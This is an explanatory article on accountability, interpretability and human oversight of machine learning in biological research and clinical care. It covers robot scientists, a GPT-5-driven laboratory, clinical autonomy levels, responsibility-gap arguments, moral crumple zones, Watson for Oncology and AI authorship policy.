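# Accountability, interpretability and human oversight in data-driven life sciences and automated research

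## How machine learning takes part in biological research and medical decisions

Machine learning is a family of methods for building software from examples. Biologists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, to choose which compounds to test as drugs and, in some laboratories, to decide which experiment the robots should run next. Doctors use it to read scans, to spot patients who may be getting worse and, more recently, to prepare orders and messages. In both settings, a program now does part of the work that a trained person used to do and answer for. That person did not write the program and may not be able to follow how it works. This has led to interest in accountability (who answers for the result), interpretability (whether anyone can follow how it came about) and human oversight (whether people can still step in).

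### Written rules and learned models

An ordinary program follows instructions written by people. DENDRAL, a Stanford University project of the 1960s and 1970s, worked this way. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts it as the first expert system. Its makers encoded chemists' knowledge as rules, and the program applied them to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. When such a program gives a wrong answer, a chemist can look for the rule at fault.

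A learned model has no such list of rules. In medicine, according to *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024), an algorithm extracts patterns and correlations from a large body of data, builds a model from them and returns a probability for each new case.

What "builds a model" means is easiest to see in a small example. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, built a laboratory robot, Eve, to look for drugs against tropical diseases. Each compound enters Eve's software as a long list of yes-or-no features, which record the chains of atoms that occur in it. The software then looks for one weight per feature, so that adding up the weights of a compound's features gives roughly the activity that the robot measured. With x_i for the features of compound i, y_i for its measured activity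 and w for the weights, it picks the w that minimises

Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which limits how much a few noisy readings can change the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the software has the weights, it can score an untested compound.

The deep neural networks behind tools such as AlphaFold 2, whose database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, learn by adjusting weights until their outputs match the training examples. These networks have many millions of weights, arranged in layers, and few correspond to anything a biologist could name.

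### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Further training enables it to answer questions, summarise papers and write code. The prediction training rewards likely text, which can be false. King lists invented references and plausible but unsupported hypotheses among the faults of such systems.

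A research agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. Software carries out the model's output as commands, such as a literature search or a piece of code to run, and returns the results to it as text, so the system can split a goal into smaller tasks, inspect the results and change its plan. One early example, ChemCrow, connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools. It planned and carried out selected syntheses, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that it worked inside a workflow that experts had designed. Errors become more serious when the tools include laboratory instruments. King observes that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment or hurt someone, whereas a false sentence is a nuisance.

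In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) promote their own system and criticize existing research agents for not keeping intermediate results from one cycle to the next. They also find the links from hypothesis to evidence to claim weak, and the limits of human authority over validation and publication unclear.

Hospitals are trying out AI agents too. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) finds promising uses in diagnosis, paperwork and patient communication, but the evidence comes mostly from technical tests, prototypes and conceptual papers. Few prospective studies have examined these agents in routine care.

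### The cycle of a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with an algorithm that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. King describes the cycle in seven steps: represent what is known, select an experiment, translate it into a protocol that machines can run, carry it out, collect and analyse the data, update the model or the hypotheses, and repeat. To be self-driving, a laboratory must automate the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results as well as the physical work.

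The design goes back to two robots from King's group, Adam and Eve. Adam, in service from the end of 2005, formed and tested hypotheses about which yeast genes encode which enzymes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam's experiments confirmed 12 of 20 hypotheses. Eve applied the same approach to drug screening, and researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have since added language models and automated reasoning to it for new work on yeast, according to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

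A recent experiment illustrates each step. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that the company Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. The task was to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. A reaction mixture has many ingredients, so the number of possible recipes is enormous.

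In the first round, GPT-5 relied on what it had learned in training, because the team supplied no example reactions. It generated recipes in plate-sized batches, and each 384-well plate held 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. GPT-5's selections didn't follow a formula that a reader could check, whereas Eve selects compounds 64 at a time using a formula that favours high predicted activity and high uncertainty.

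GPT-5 had to submit each plate design as a structured file, and a validation program checked the layout, controls and volumes before Ginkgo's software turned the file into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly the test protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the yields and wrote notebook entries on trends and odd results, along with hypotheses and the next set of recipes. After six rounds in six months, the laboratory had tested 29,527 recipes. The best one made protein at $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27 percent more protein.

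It is hard to say how much of the 40 percent saving came from the machine. Copies of the same recipe gave widely scattered results at first, so staff reformulated some of the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. Between the third and fourth rounds, they switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract, and for the fourth they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the rival recipe. Costs and yields then improved sharply, but the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The $698 figure was also calculated from the rival team's paper rather than measured in a side-by-side run.

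The validation program could reject a plate that the robots were unable to make, but an experiment they can carry out may still be a poor test. King treats every step in the cycle as a possible point of failure, since a robot may receive the right command and carry it out incorrectly, or a statistical analysis may be correct but address the wrong question.

People have stayed close to most of these laboratories. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, place most of them at the third of five levels of autonomy, where the system runs whole cycles and needs a person only when something unusual happens. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, that person may be a graduate student who gets an alert at night and tries to fix a jammed rack from bed, as described in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

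### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Scales for laboratories rank machines by how much of the scientific method they perform. In a hospital, who authorised an action matters more. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) therefore propose a scale based on whether the system has the authority to carry out an action and whether a person authorised that action for that particular case. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical kidney patient whose blood test shows too much potassium.

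| Level | Name | What the system does for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Answers the doctor's question about which drugs raise potassium, with references |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Flags the result and recommends stopping one of the patient's drugs |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order to stop the drug, which takes effect only if the doctor approves it |
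| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders a repeat blood test by itself whenever the result falls in a range that the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's potassium for months, changing doses and revising its own plan as results arrive |

Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a given workflow, not a product, so the same software can be A1 for drug doses and A3 for appointment reminders.

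Most AI tools that doctors can buy today rank low on any such scale. OpenEvidence, a search tool that gives physicians referenced answers from the medical literature, fits A0, and software that helps radiologists find abnormalities fits A1. Cato Institute's *AI in Clinical Practice* describes both kinds of tool. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) puts most commercial products on the two lowest levels of its own four-level scale and calls for progress to higher levels. The 20 developers, implementers and users interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) similarly reported that vendors promise autonomy but the systems run under near-total human oversight. Exceptions include the prescribing pilots in Utah, which are moving towards A3.

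The step from A1 to A2 can weaken a doctor's review, even though a doctor decides in both cases. At A1, advice has no effect until somebody opens the chart and enters the drug, the dose and the patient, which gives them a chance to notice a problem. At A2, the order already exists, and the doctor may only have to click to approve it. Liu and Liu therefore ask for authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A hurried click may be explicit without being informed. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes a design that has an agent prepare low-risk work for review and deliberately slows the clinician down at risky points.

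Moving from A2 to A3 removes human approval of each action. A person has decided what the system may do in general, but nobody decides about the individual patient at the time, so an error can take effect before anyone sees it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that reads a patient's data, matches them to an insurer's criteria and submits a determination on the hospital's behalf. Any mistake is already in an outside system by the time someone checks, and the danger depends on how long it takes for someone to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that human checks help most before an action that is serious or hard to reverse, and help little as a nominal final step. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places the critical transition at the point where a system moves from giving advice to carrying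 out delegated tasks.

At A4, the limits may need to change over time. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes that a long-running agent's permissions depend on the patient's accumulated state and on how far a mistake could still be corrected. A critical change could immediately suspend the agent's power to act, while monitoring continues.

The scale does not measure risk, since an insurance form at A3 may matter less than a missed warning at A1. It is also new, and Liu and Liu themselves call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

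### Two failures

Suppose a hospital runs a model that estimates, every hour, each ward patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and pages a nurse when the estimate passes 10 percent. The estimate for a 71-year-old man, two days after bowel surgery, stays at 6 percent all night. His nurse has eleven other patients and goes to the ones with alarms. By morning he is in intensive care, and two days later he dies. The system in this hypothetical case never placed or changed an order, and it is at A1, below both of the boundaries that Liu and Liu single out.

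One of the 20 hypotheses from Adam, a laboratory robot, was that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Adam ran growth tests with 11 nutrients, and the results fitted the hypothesis. But the gene also encodes part of a kinase, an enzyme that regulates other proteins, and that could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast metabolism did not include control by kinases, so the software did not evaluate this alternative. Sparkes and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, though they say the gene may have both functions.

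Responsibility for such results can be hard to assign. In the hospital, a manufacturer fitted the model, a committee chose the 10 percent threshold and the nurse followed her employer's training, so each can blame the others. In the laboratory, Adam chose both the hypothesis and the test, but its makers reported the mistake.

Adam's makers could understand how its result came about because they had written its model of metabolism in logic and could see what the model lacked. The doctors who review the man's death may have little more than a column of sixes from which to work out how the result in his case came about.

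A person may not be able to catch the error in time. The hospital can truthfully say that a nurse responds to every alarm, but there was no alarm for this patient. Adam's makers used conventional manual experiments to verify 3 of its 12 confirmed conclusions, and a laboratory that tests almost 5,000 recipes a month would struggle to check even a quarter of its results by hand.

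## What accountability is, and whether automation can leave no one responsible

The family of the man who died of sepsis will probably ask what caused his death, whether anyone is to blame and whether they will receive compensation. Accountability is the further question of whether anyone has to answer them.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and many writers on AI use this definition. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be the actor's manager, but also a court, a parliament or a journalist.

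Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to determine whether a given official was accountable. His definition therefore excludes much of what people usually mean by the word. Publishing information is not enough, because it may never reach anyone who can demand an explanation. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't count either, because an actor gives an account of what it has already done. The definition requires possible consequences, but they can be informal. An ombudsman often has no power to punish an agency, but a critical report can lead parliament to put pressure on the minister in charge, and bad publicity can end a career.

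The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning score, is a useful test of this definition. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. The manufacturer later replaced the model, but *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that publication of the findings did not in itself oblige the manufacturer or any hospital to respond by a given date. Accountability in Bovens's sense was incomplete because there was no forum to which somebody owed an explanation.

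### Cause, blame and liability

People often use "responsible" to mean several things at once. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their actions contributed to it, and a storm or a faulty valve can be too. A person is morally responsible if blame or praise would be fitting, which usually requires that they had some control and knew what they were doing. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers frequently confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer for what happened.

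In the sepsis case, these may not all fall on the same person or organization. The committee that set the alarm at 10 percent contributed to the man's death, because an alarm at 5 percent would have brought the nurse to his bed. Whether the committee deserves blame depends on what it knew. If it had tested a lower threshold and found that false alarms overwhelmed the nurses, its choice may have been sensible even though it contributed to his death. The manufacturer might still have to pay compensation in a country where liability for defective products doesn't depend on fault. A medical director who joined the hospital last month may have to explain all this to the family because answering for the hospital is her job, even though she contributed nothing to the death, deserves no blame and owes no money.

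They separate differently in Adam's mistake about the yeast gene YIL033C. Both the robot and its makers, who had left kinases out of its model, helped to cause the false conclusion. It would be harsh to blame the makers, since every model leaves something out and they reported the error themselves. Nobody was hurt, so there was nothing to compensate. The makers were still accountable because they had put their names to the work. Other yeast biologists could challenge the claim, and scientists who can't defend their results lose standing.

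In both examples, the people who must answer may have done nothing wrong. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives some reasons for choosing such people: they hold a senior position, can explain the system, or have the money to pay. An institution that wants accountability has to settle who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. If it waits until after an accident, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

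### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that, as computers took over important tasks, people would less often step forward to answer for harm. She described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since applied to machine learning.

The problem of many hands arises because no single person makes a complex system. One team defines the task and gathers the data, another picks a type of model, and a third trains many versions and keeps the one with the best test score. A fourth may monitor the model in use. A flaw that later hurts somebody can enter at any of these stages. Developers also build on general-purpose models from other companies, which many people helped make. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can solve, so the difficulty doesn't excuse anyone from trying.

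The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. With ordinary software, this is often a poor excuse, because a programmer could have found the faulty line, but machine learning makes it more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that was 94 percent accurate in testing. If it misses a cancer, its developers can say they always expected some errors. If its accuracy falls well below 94 percent in real clinics, they can call that a bug, when the cause may be their own negligence or a change in the patients.

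People can also blame the computer, since it may now do a task that used to belong to someone in a position of responsibility. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it has no intentions and can't answer for anything. Cooper and colleagues dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from the people who build, own and operate the system.

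Ownership without liability is the most direct of the four. A software company keeps the rights to its product and the income from it, but has customers click to accept terms that disclaim responsibility for any damage the product may do.

All four barriers come from the way companies make and sell software, which people could change. The barriers make it hard to find who is responsible, which assumes that somebody is. Another argument is that nobody is responsible for what some machines do.

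### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) begins with ordinary machines. The maker specifies what a machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. Even a candle comes with an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that continually adjusts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The operator can say that he gave no command to ignore the 34th floor. In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

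1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. What a learning machine does depends on the data and surroundings from which it learns, so its makers and operators cannot predict or control its behaviour in a particular case.
3. Makers and operators are therefore not responsible for that behaviour.
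4. Nobody else has enough control over it either.
5. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks like medical diagnosis. Society must then either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the gap.

The claim that responsibility requires control is convincing for blame. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and the rover falls into a hole, few people would blame the technician. But Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the law can make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. The medical director also owed the family an explanation for something she had never controlled. So even if every later step of the argument is sound, it shows only that nobody is to blame.

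It is also unclear how much a person needs to foresee to be responsible. Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics can't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee against an error. This standard is too strict. We blame someone who speeds past a school because he knew enough about the danger, even though he had no idea which child might step into the road. Knowing a model's error rate can likewise be enough to make someone responsible for taking the risk, even if nobody could have said which patient would suffer.

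The claim that learned behaviour escapes control is truer of some machines than of others. It applies well to the lift, which learns by trial and error while people are using it and cannot learn without making some errors. A model whose weights stay fixed after training is easier to assess. Its developers can run it on thousands of old patient records and count the mistakes before any doctor sees it. Matthias himself says that people can inspect and correct what a symbolic system such as Adam has stored.

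In Matthias's own medical example, the programmer has more control than Matthias allows. The program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images and is intended for rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and took less care to avoid false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is not responsible for a false alarm. That may be right, but somebody still decided that more healthy people would be told they had cancer so that fewer sick people would go untreated. Whoever made that decision could not control individual errors but did choose which kind would be common, and it is reasonable to ask them to defend that choice.

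Matthias also argues that having an expert check each diagnosis would be pointless, because the program exists for places without one. Most clinical AI today works alongside a doctor, so this argument is weaker in a modern hospital than in his example. It is stronger in an automated laboratory that produces results faster than its staff can repeat them.

Step 4 gets the least attention in his paper and is probably the weakest. Doctors who used the Epic Sepsis Model saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not know how many cases it missed overall. A hospital with thousands of records could have found out. Doctors may therefore lack the knowledge that blame requires, while the people who bought the system have it or could easily get it. Kiener (2025) even argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm.

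These objections do not apply to every case. A company tests a model thoroughly and discloses its limits, and a hospital uses it as intended, but the model makes a known but rare kind of error that injures a patient. In that case, there may be nobody to blame.

### Three replies

One reply is that people can deserve blame for choosing to use an unpredictable system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a military commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could not predict the deaths, but he knew the system was unpredictable. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is more controversial to blame the developers, who have less say in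 such decisions. Matthias leaves some room for this reply, since he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without proper warnings.

But this only works if it was wrong to use the system. If the alternative to Matthias's cancer program is no diagnosis, using it may be right, and a patient who gets a false alarm still has nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, consider this acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates that as long as the risks are as low as possible and no one bears an unfair share. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

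Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that no one will be to blame for some harms. But they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI. If engineers alone decide how safe a system must be, they also decide when they are at fault.

Another reply is to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes requiring hospitals to document the chain of accountability before using a system. The document would name who is responsible for developing, integrating, locally testing and monitoring the model, training its users and reviewing incidents, and who has the authority to switch it off.

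In *AI And Drug Development Decisions*, Hayes-Mota describes what happens when someone asks who is responsible for a cancer target that an algorithm selected. The chief data officer refers them to the chief scientific officer, who refers them to the developers. The developers reply that they only built a tool and that the scientists make the decisions. Hayes-Mota wants a named person to review and sign off each important decision in which AI played a part, and holds the board accountable for the overall strategy.

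This breaks the circle and also helps assign blame. Once a particular person has a duty to check the error rate every month, failing to check is that person's fault, even if the harm itself was unpredictable. But assigning a duty doesn't give anyone knowledge they lack. A chemist who signs off a model's top three compounds out of 40,000 has accepted a duty to answer for the choice, but she may be unable to tell whether any of the other 39,997 was better.

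Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that AI does not create a responsibility gap. Pessimists, who want to scale back or stop AI, and optimists, who want to bridge the gap, both assume that it exists. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that takes several forms and can adapt to new kinds of machine.

The problem is probably not special to AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harm for which no individual was clearly to blame. Tigard's claim is about how much the practice of holding people responsible can accommodate. However flexible the practice is, a particular hospital may still fail to hold anyone responsible, for example if nobody there returns the calls of the sepsis patient's family.

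### Four gaps instead of one

Some of this disagreement arises because people are talking about different gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias had in mind, exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why she made a diagnosis. Public accountability is Bovens's relation applied to public bodies, and it weakens when, for example, a government agency relies on software from a private company that won't reveal how it works. An active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use a system don't realise they have a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

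The table compares how far each of the three replies goes towards closing these gaps.

| Gap | Blame for deploying the system | Duties assigned in advance | Tigard's denial of a special gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Closes it if the deployer knew, or should have known, that the risk was unreasonable | Narrows it, since neglect of a duty can deserve blame | Denies that the technology creates it |
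| Moral accountability | Leaves it open | Leaves it open if nobody can explain the output | Leaves it open in practice |
| Public accountability | Leaves it open unless a forum can investigate the decision | Closes it if a forum can question the named person and act on the answers | Leaves it open in practice |
| Active responsibility | Narrows it by giving deployers a reason to be careful | Closes it if people also have the skill, time and authority they need | Leaves it open in practice |

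Technical and legal remedies are partial too. Better explanations of a model's output could help a doctor talk to her patient, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider them neither necessary nor sufficient for closing the gaps. An explanation that experts reconstruct months after a harm comes too late to help anyone prevent it. No-fault compensation schemes get money to injured people, but a rich company may simply pay and carry on as before.

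Their own proposal is that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", which requires two things. First, the whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. Second, for each relevant action, at least one person must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be aware that others may rightly hold them responsible for that action. In the sepsis case, that might be a physician who knows how often the model misses patients and has the authority to lower the threshold. The second condition addresses Matthias's problem, because to meet it a hospital must create the knowledge and control that he found missing, which is much harder than naming a responsible person.

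### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, in which the blame falls on a person who had little control. She called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

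One example is the Uber test car that ran over a pedestrian while driving in automated mode with a human operator on board. Its sensing system had failed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process that followed for its narrow notion of control, which directed attention to the operator rather than the wider organisation that designed and regulated the test.

Doctors may be in a similar position. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, describe a "responsibility paradox" in which the physician formally makes the final decision, but the information behind it comes from systems she did not design and cannot fully inspect or govern. In the sepsis case, the nurse is the easiest person to discipline because she was on duty and didn't go to the patient, but no alarm had alerted her.

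A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same case. When no one can fairly be blamed, people may still want a culprit, and the obvious candidate is whoever used the system last. Simply insisting that a human must always be responsible can therefore make things worse for that person without making the patient safer.

In a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026, physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that clinicians must take responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they think choosing a treatment is different because it involves deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, which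 has no single correct answer. Clinical trials also reflect the people who took part in them, and many patients have other illnesses or other goals. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer. Parsons and Rodman argue that "someone must answer for that deviation", and that a machine can't because it has nothing to lose.

None of this depends on the machine making mistakes, so more accurate models would not refute it. But the clinician may not have to be the one who answers, since a hospital or a manufacturer also has plenty to lose. The best reason for choosing her is that she talks to the patient, knows what he is willing to risk and will probably see him again. This strongly supports making her answer for the choice of treatment, but gives little reason to make her answer for a defect in the training data.

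Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. This condition guards against Elish's worry if hospitals take it seriously. A doctor who approves forty prepared orders in an hour has a stake in the outcome, but she can hardly have reasoned about each order. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, her signature doesn't amount to ownership, and a hospital that treats it as ownership has made her the crumple zone that Elish describes.

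### Research agents

In their Hastings Center Report essay *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) describe how this gap could arise in science. They suggest that researchers who rely too heavily on AI agents may stop paying attention, like drivers who fall asleep at the wheel of partly automated cars. If an AI agent then produces a false result, it can't be accountable, because it isn't a moral agent. The researchers may not be fully responsible either if they had too little training, did not know the agent's limitations or were unable to check the result, which would leave no one fully responsible.

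If no one bears full responsibility but several people each bear part of it, a forum still has somebody to question. A researcher who lacked training had a supervisor or an institution that let her use the agent anyway, and one who didn't know its limitations could perhaps have read about them. The hardest case is a result that nobody can verify because it is too complex for people to understand. Even then, the team chose to publish it or act on it, and could have waited. This is the same argument as the one about deployment, and it is stronger in a laboratory than in an emergency ward, because a research group can usually delay a conclusion without endangering anyone.

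Hosseini and colleagues also worry that governments may base decisions about farming, public health or the environment on a faulty published result, and that agents could help somebody design a pathogen or a toxin. Automation may also weaken the forum. Whistleblowers have exposed some of the worst cases of scientific misconduct, and a laboratory that replaces people with agents has fewer people who might notice a problem and speak up. Those who remain may lose the skills they need to challenge the agents' work. Accountability can therefore weaken even when it is clear who the actor is.

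The essay recommends that scientists decide which tasks they should not fully automate, and that research teams consider appointing an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of the work that AI contributed. This would go beyond the usual rules of authorship. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes a temptation to delegate more to such systems than is warranted and then fail to supervise them, which a guarantor might also counter. But the guarantor needs enough time and expertise to test the work, and the power to stop its publication. A junior researcher who is given the title without these is in the same position as the nurse.

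### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, a program IBM developed with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, recommended treatments for cancer patients. Several hospitals used it, but internal documents and later reporting revealed that it produced unsafe and incorrect recommendations. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* also criticises its development for lacking a process to follow results over time and adapt the system to what clinicians found.

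*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses what it calls an "accountability vacuum", using Watson as one of several documented cases. The term means that institutions had not clearly assigned the duties of designing, buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, or did not carry them out consistently. It does not mean that there was no law.

Suppose that an oncologist at one of these hospitals had followed an unsafe recommendation from Watson and harmed a patient. The patient, the hospital and the body that licenses doctors could all have questioned her, and she might have been sued or lost her licence. She could have explained why she trusted Watson and whether the treatment had seemed reasonable to her, but not why Watson recommended it.

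The hospital's managers had different questions to answer, about why they bought the system and whether they had first tried it on their own patients' records. Their board or a health authority could have asked these questions and made them stop using the system. A patient would have found this harder, since patients rarely know which software a hospital has bought or who approved it.

IBM had the most to explain. As a customer, a hospital could question the company and threaten to cancel the contract, but it would have needed to know what to ask, and the evidence was in IBM's internal documents. A court could have demanded those documents, but only after somebody had suffered harm, suspected the software and sued. The doctors in New York who helped to develop Watson were even harder to hold to account, because a patient at another hospital had no relationship with them and no obvious forum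 in which to question them.

The oncologist thus faced the most direct consequences and knew the least about the system's faults. This is much closer to Elish's crumple zone than to Matthias's gap. The internal documents show that people at IBM knew of unsafe recommendations, so the company could foresee the harm and could have warned its customers or withdrawn the product. It is harder to say which individuals deserve blame, because the people who knew of the problem may have lacked the authority to act on it.

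Journalists did much of the questioning. Bovens accepts that a journalist can be a forum and that reputational damage can be a consequence. But IBM's duty to answer reporters was informal at best, and patients can't count on someone leaking the right documents. Agyei proposes a framework that would assign duties for the whole life of a system, require investigation of incidents and give patients a route to redress. Hospitals could adopt some of this without new laws, for instance by buying clinical software only from sellers that agree to report every unsafe recommendation they find.

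## Who answers for a study that a machine carried out

A patient harmed by Watson's advice would have struggled to find the right person to question. Readers of a scientific paper can start with its named authors, and journals, universities and funders also go to them first when a result looks wrong. This works badly if a machine did most of the work and the authors can't explain it.

### What an author vouches for

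Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions that every author must meet. Authors must have contributed substantially to the study's design or to its data and their interpretation, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version. They must also agree to be accountable for every aspect of the work.

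A statistician who can't vouch for the surgery in a study can still meet the ICMJE's last condition, even on a paper with thirty authors. Authors agree to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of the work, including the parts they didn't do. They should know which colleague is responsible for each part and have confidence in that colleague's integrity. The corresponding author should stay available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data.

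Authors can be accountable for a paper without having composed every sentence. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as more a matter of authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence than of writing its text. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, borrow a related idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who distinguished the person who utters words from the person who composed them and the person whose position they express. When a spokesman reads out a statement that an aide wrote for a minister, the statement commits the minister. Likewise, researchers who submit a paper drafted entirely by a language model would still be committed to its claims.

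### The argument against AI authors

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several scientific papers named it as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, responded within three months. COPE (2023) ruled that AI tools cannot be authors, and the ICMJE and most publishers take the same position. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

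1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. Answering for it means defending it when others question it, and facing consequences if it was careless or dishonest.
3. An AI system can't do this.
4. So an AI system can't be an author.
5. Somebody must answer for every published study.
6. So the people who used the system must answer for what it contributed.

Step 3 is only partly obvious. A language model can reply to a referee, often persuasively, but the reply is newly generated text and may not describe how the model reached the result. The stronger reason for step 3 is that the model faces no consequences, since a university can't dismiss it and it has no reputation to protect. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

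*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, by Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, relies on moral agency instead. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but the parent is morally responsible because the parent had a duty to supervise. Resnik and his co-authors think that current research agents resemble the child, because there is too little evidence that they understand moral duties or are motivated to fulfil them. They accept that some philosophers require less for moral agency. A journal editor doesn't have to settle that dispute, because even a machine that was a moral agent would be of little use as an author until somebody found a way to sanction it.

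The Oxford Uehiro Centre published an objection to step 1. In modern science, co-authors often cannot take responsibility for a paper, and a lead author or a small group does it for them. If a postdoc who ran a single assay can be an author without being able to defend the statistics, it seems arbitrary to exclude a machine because it cannot take responsibility.

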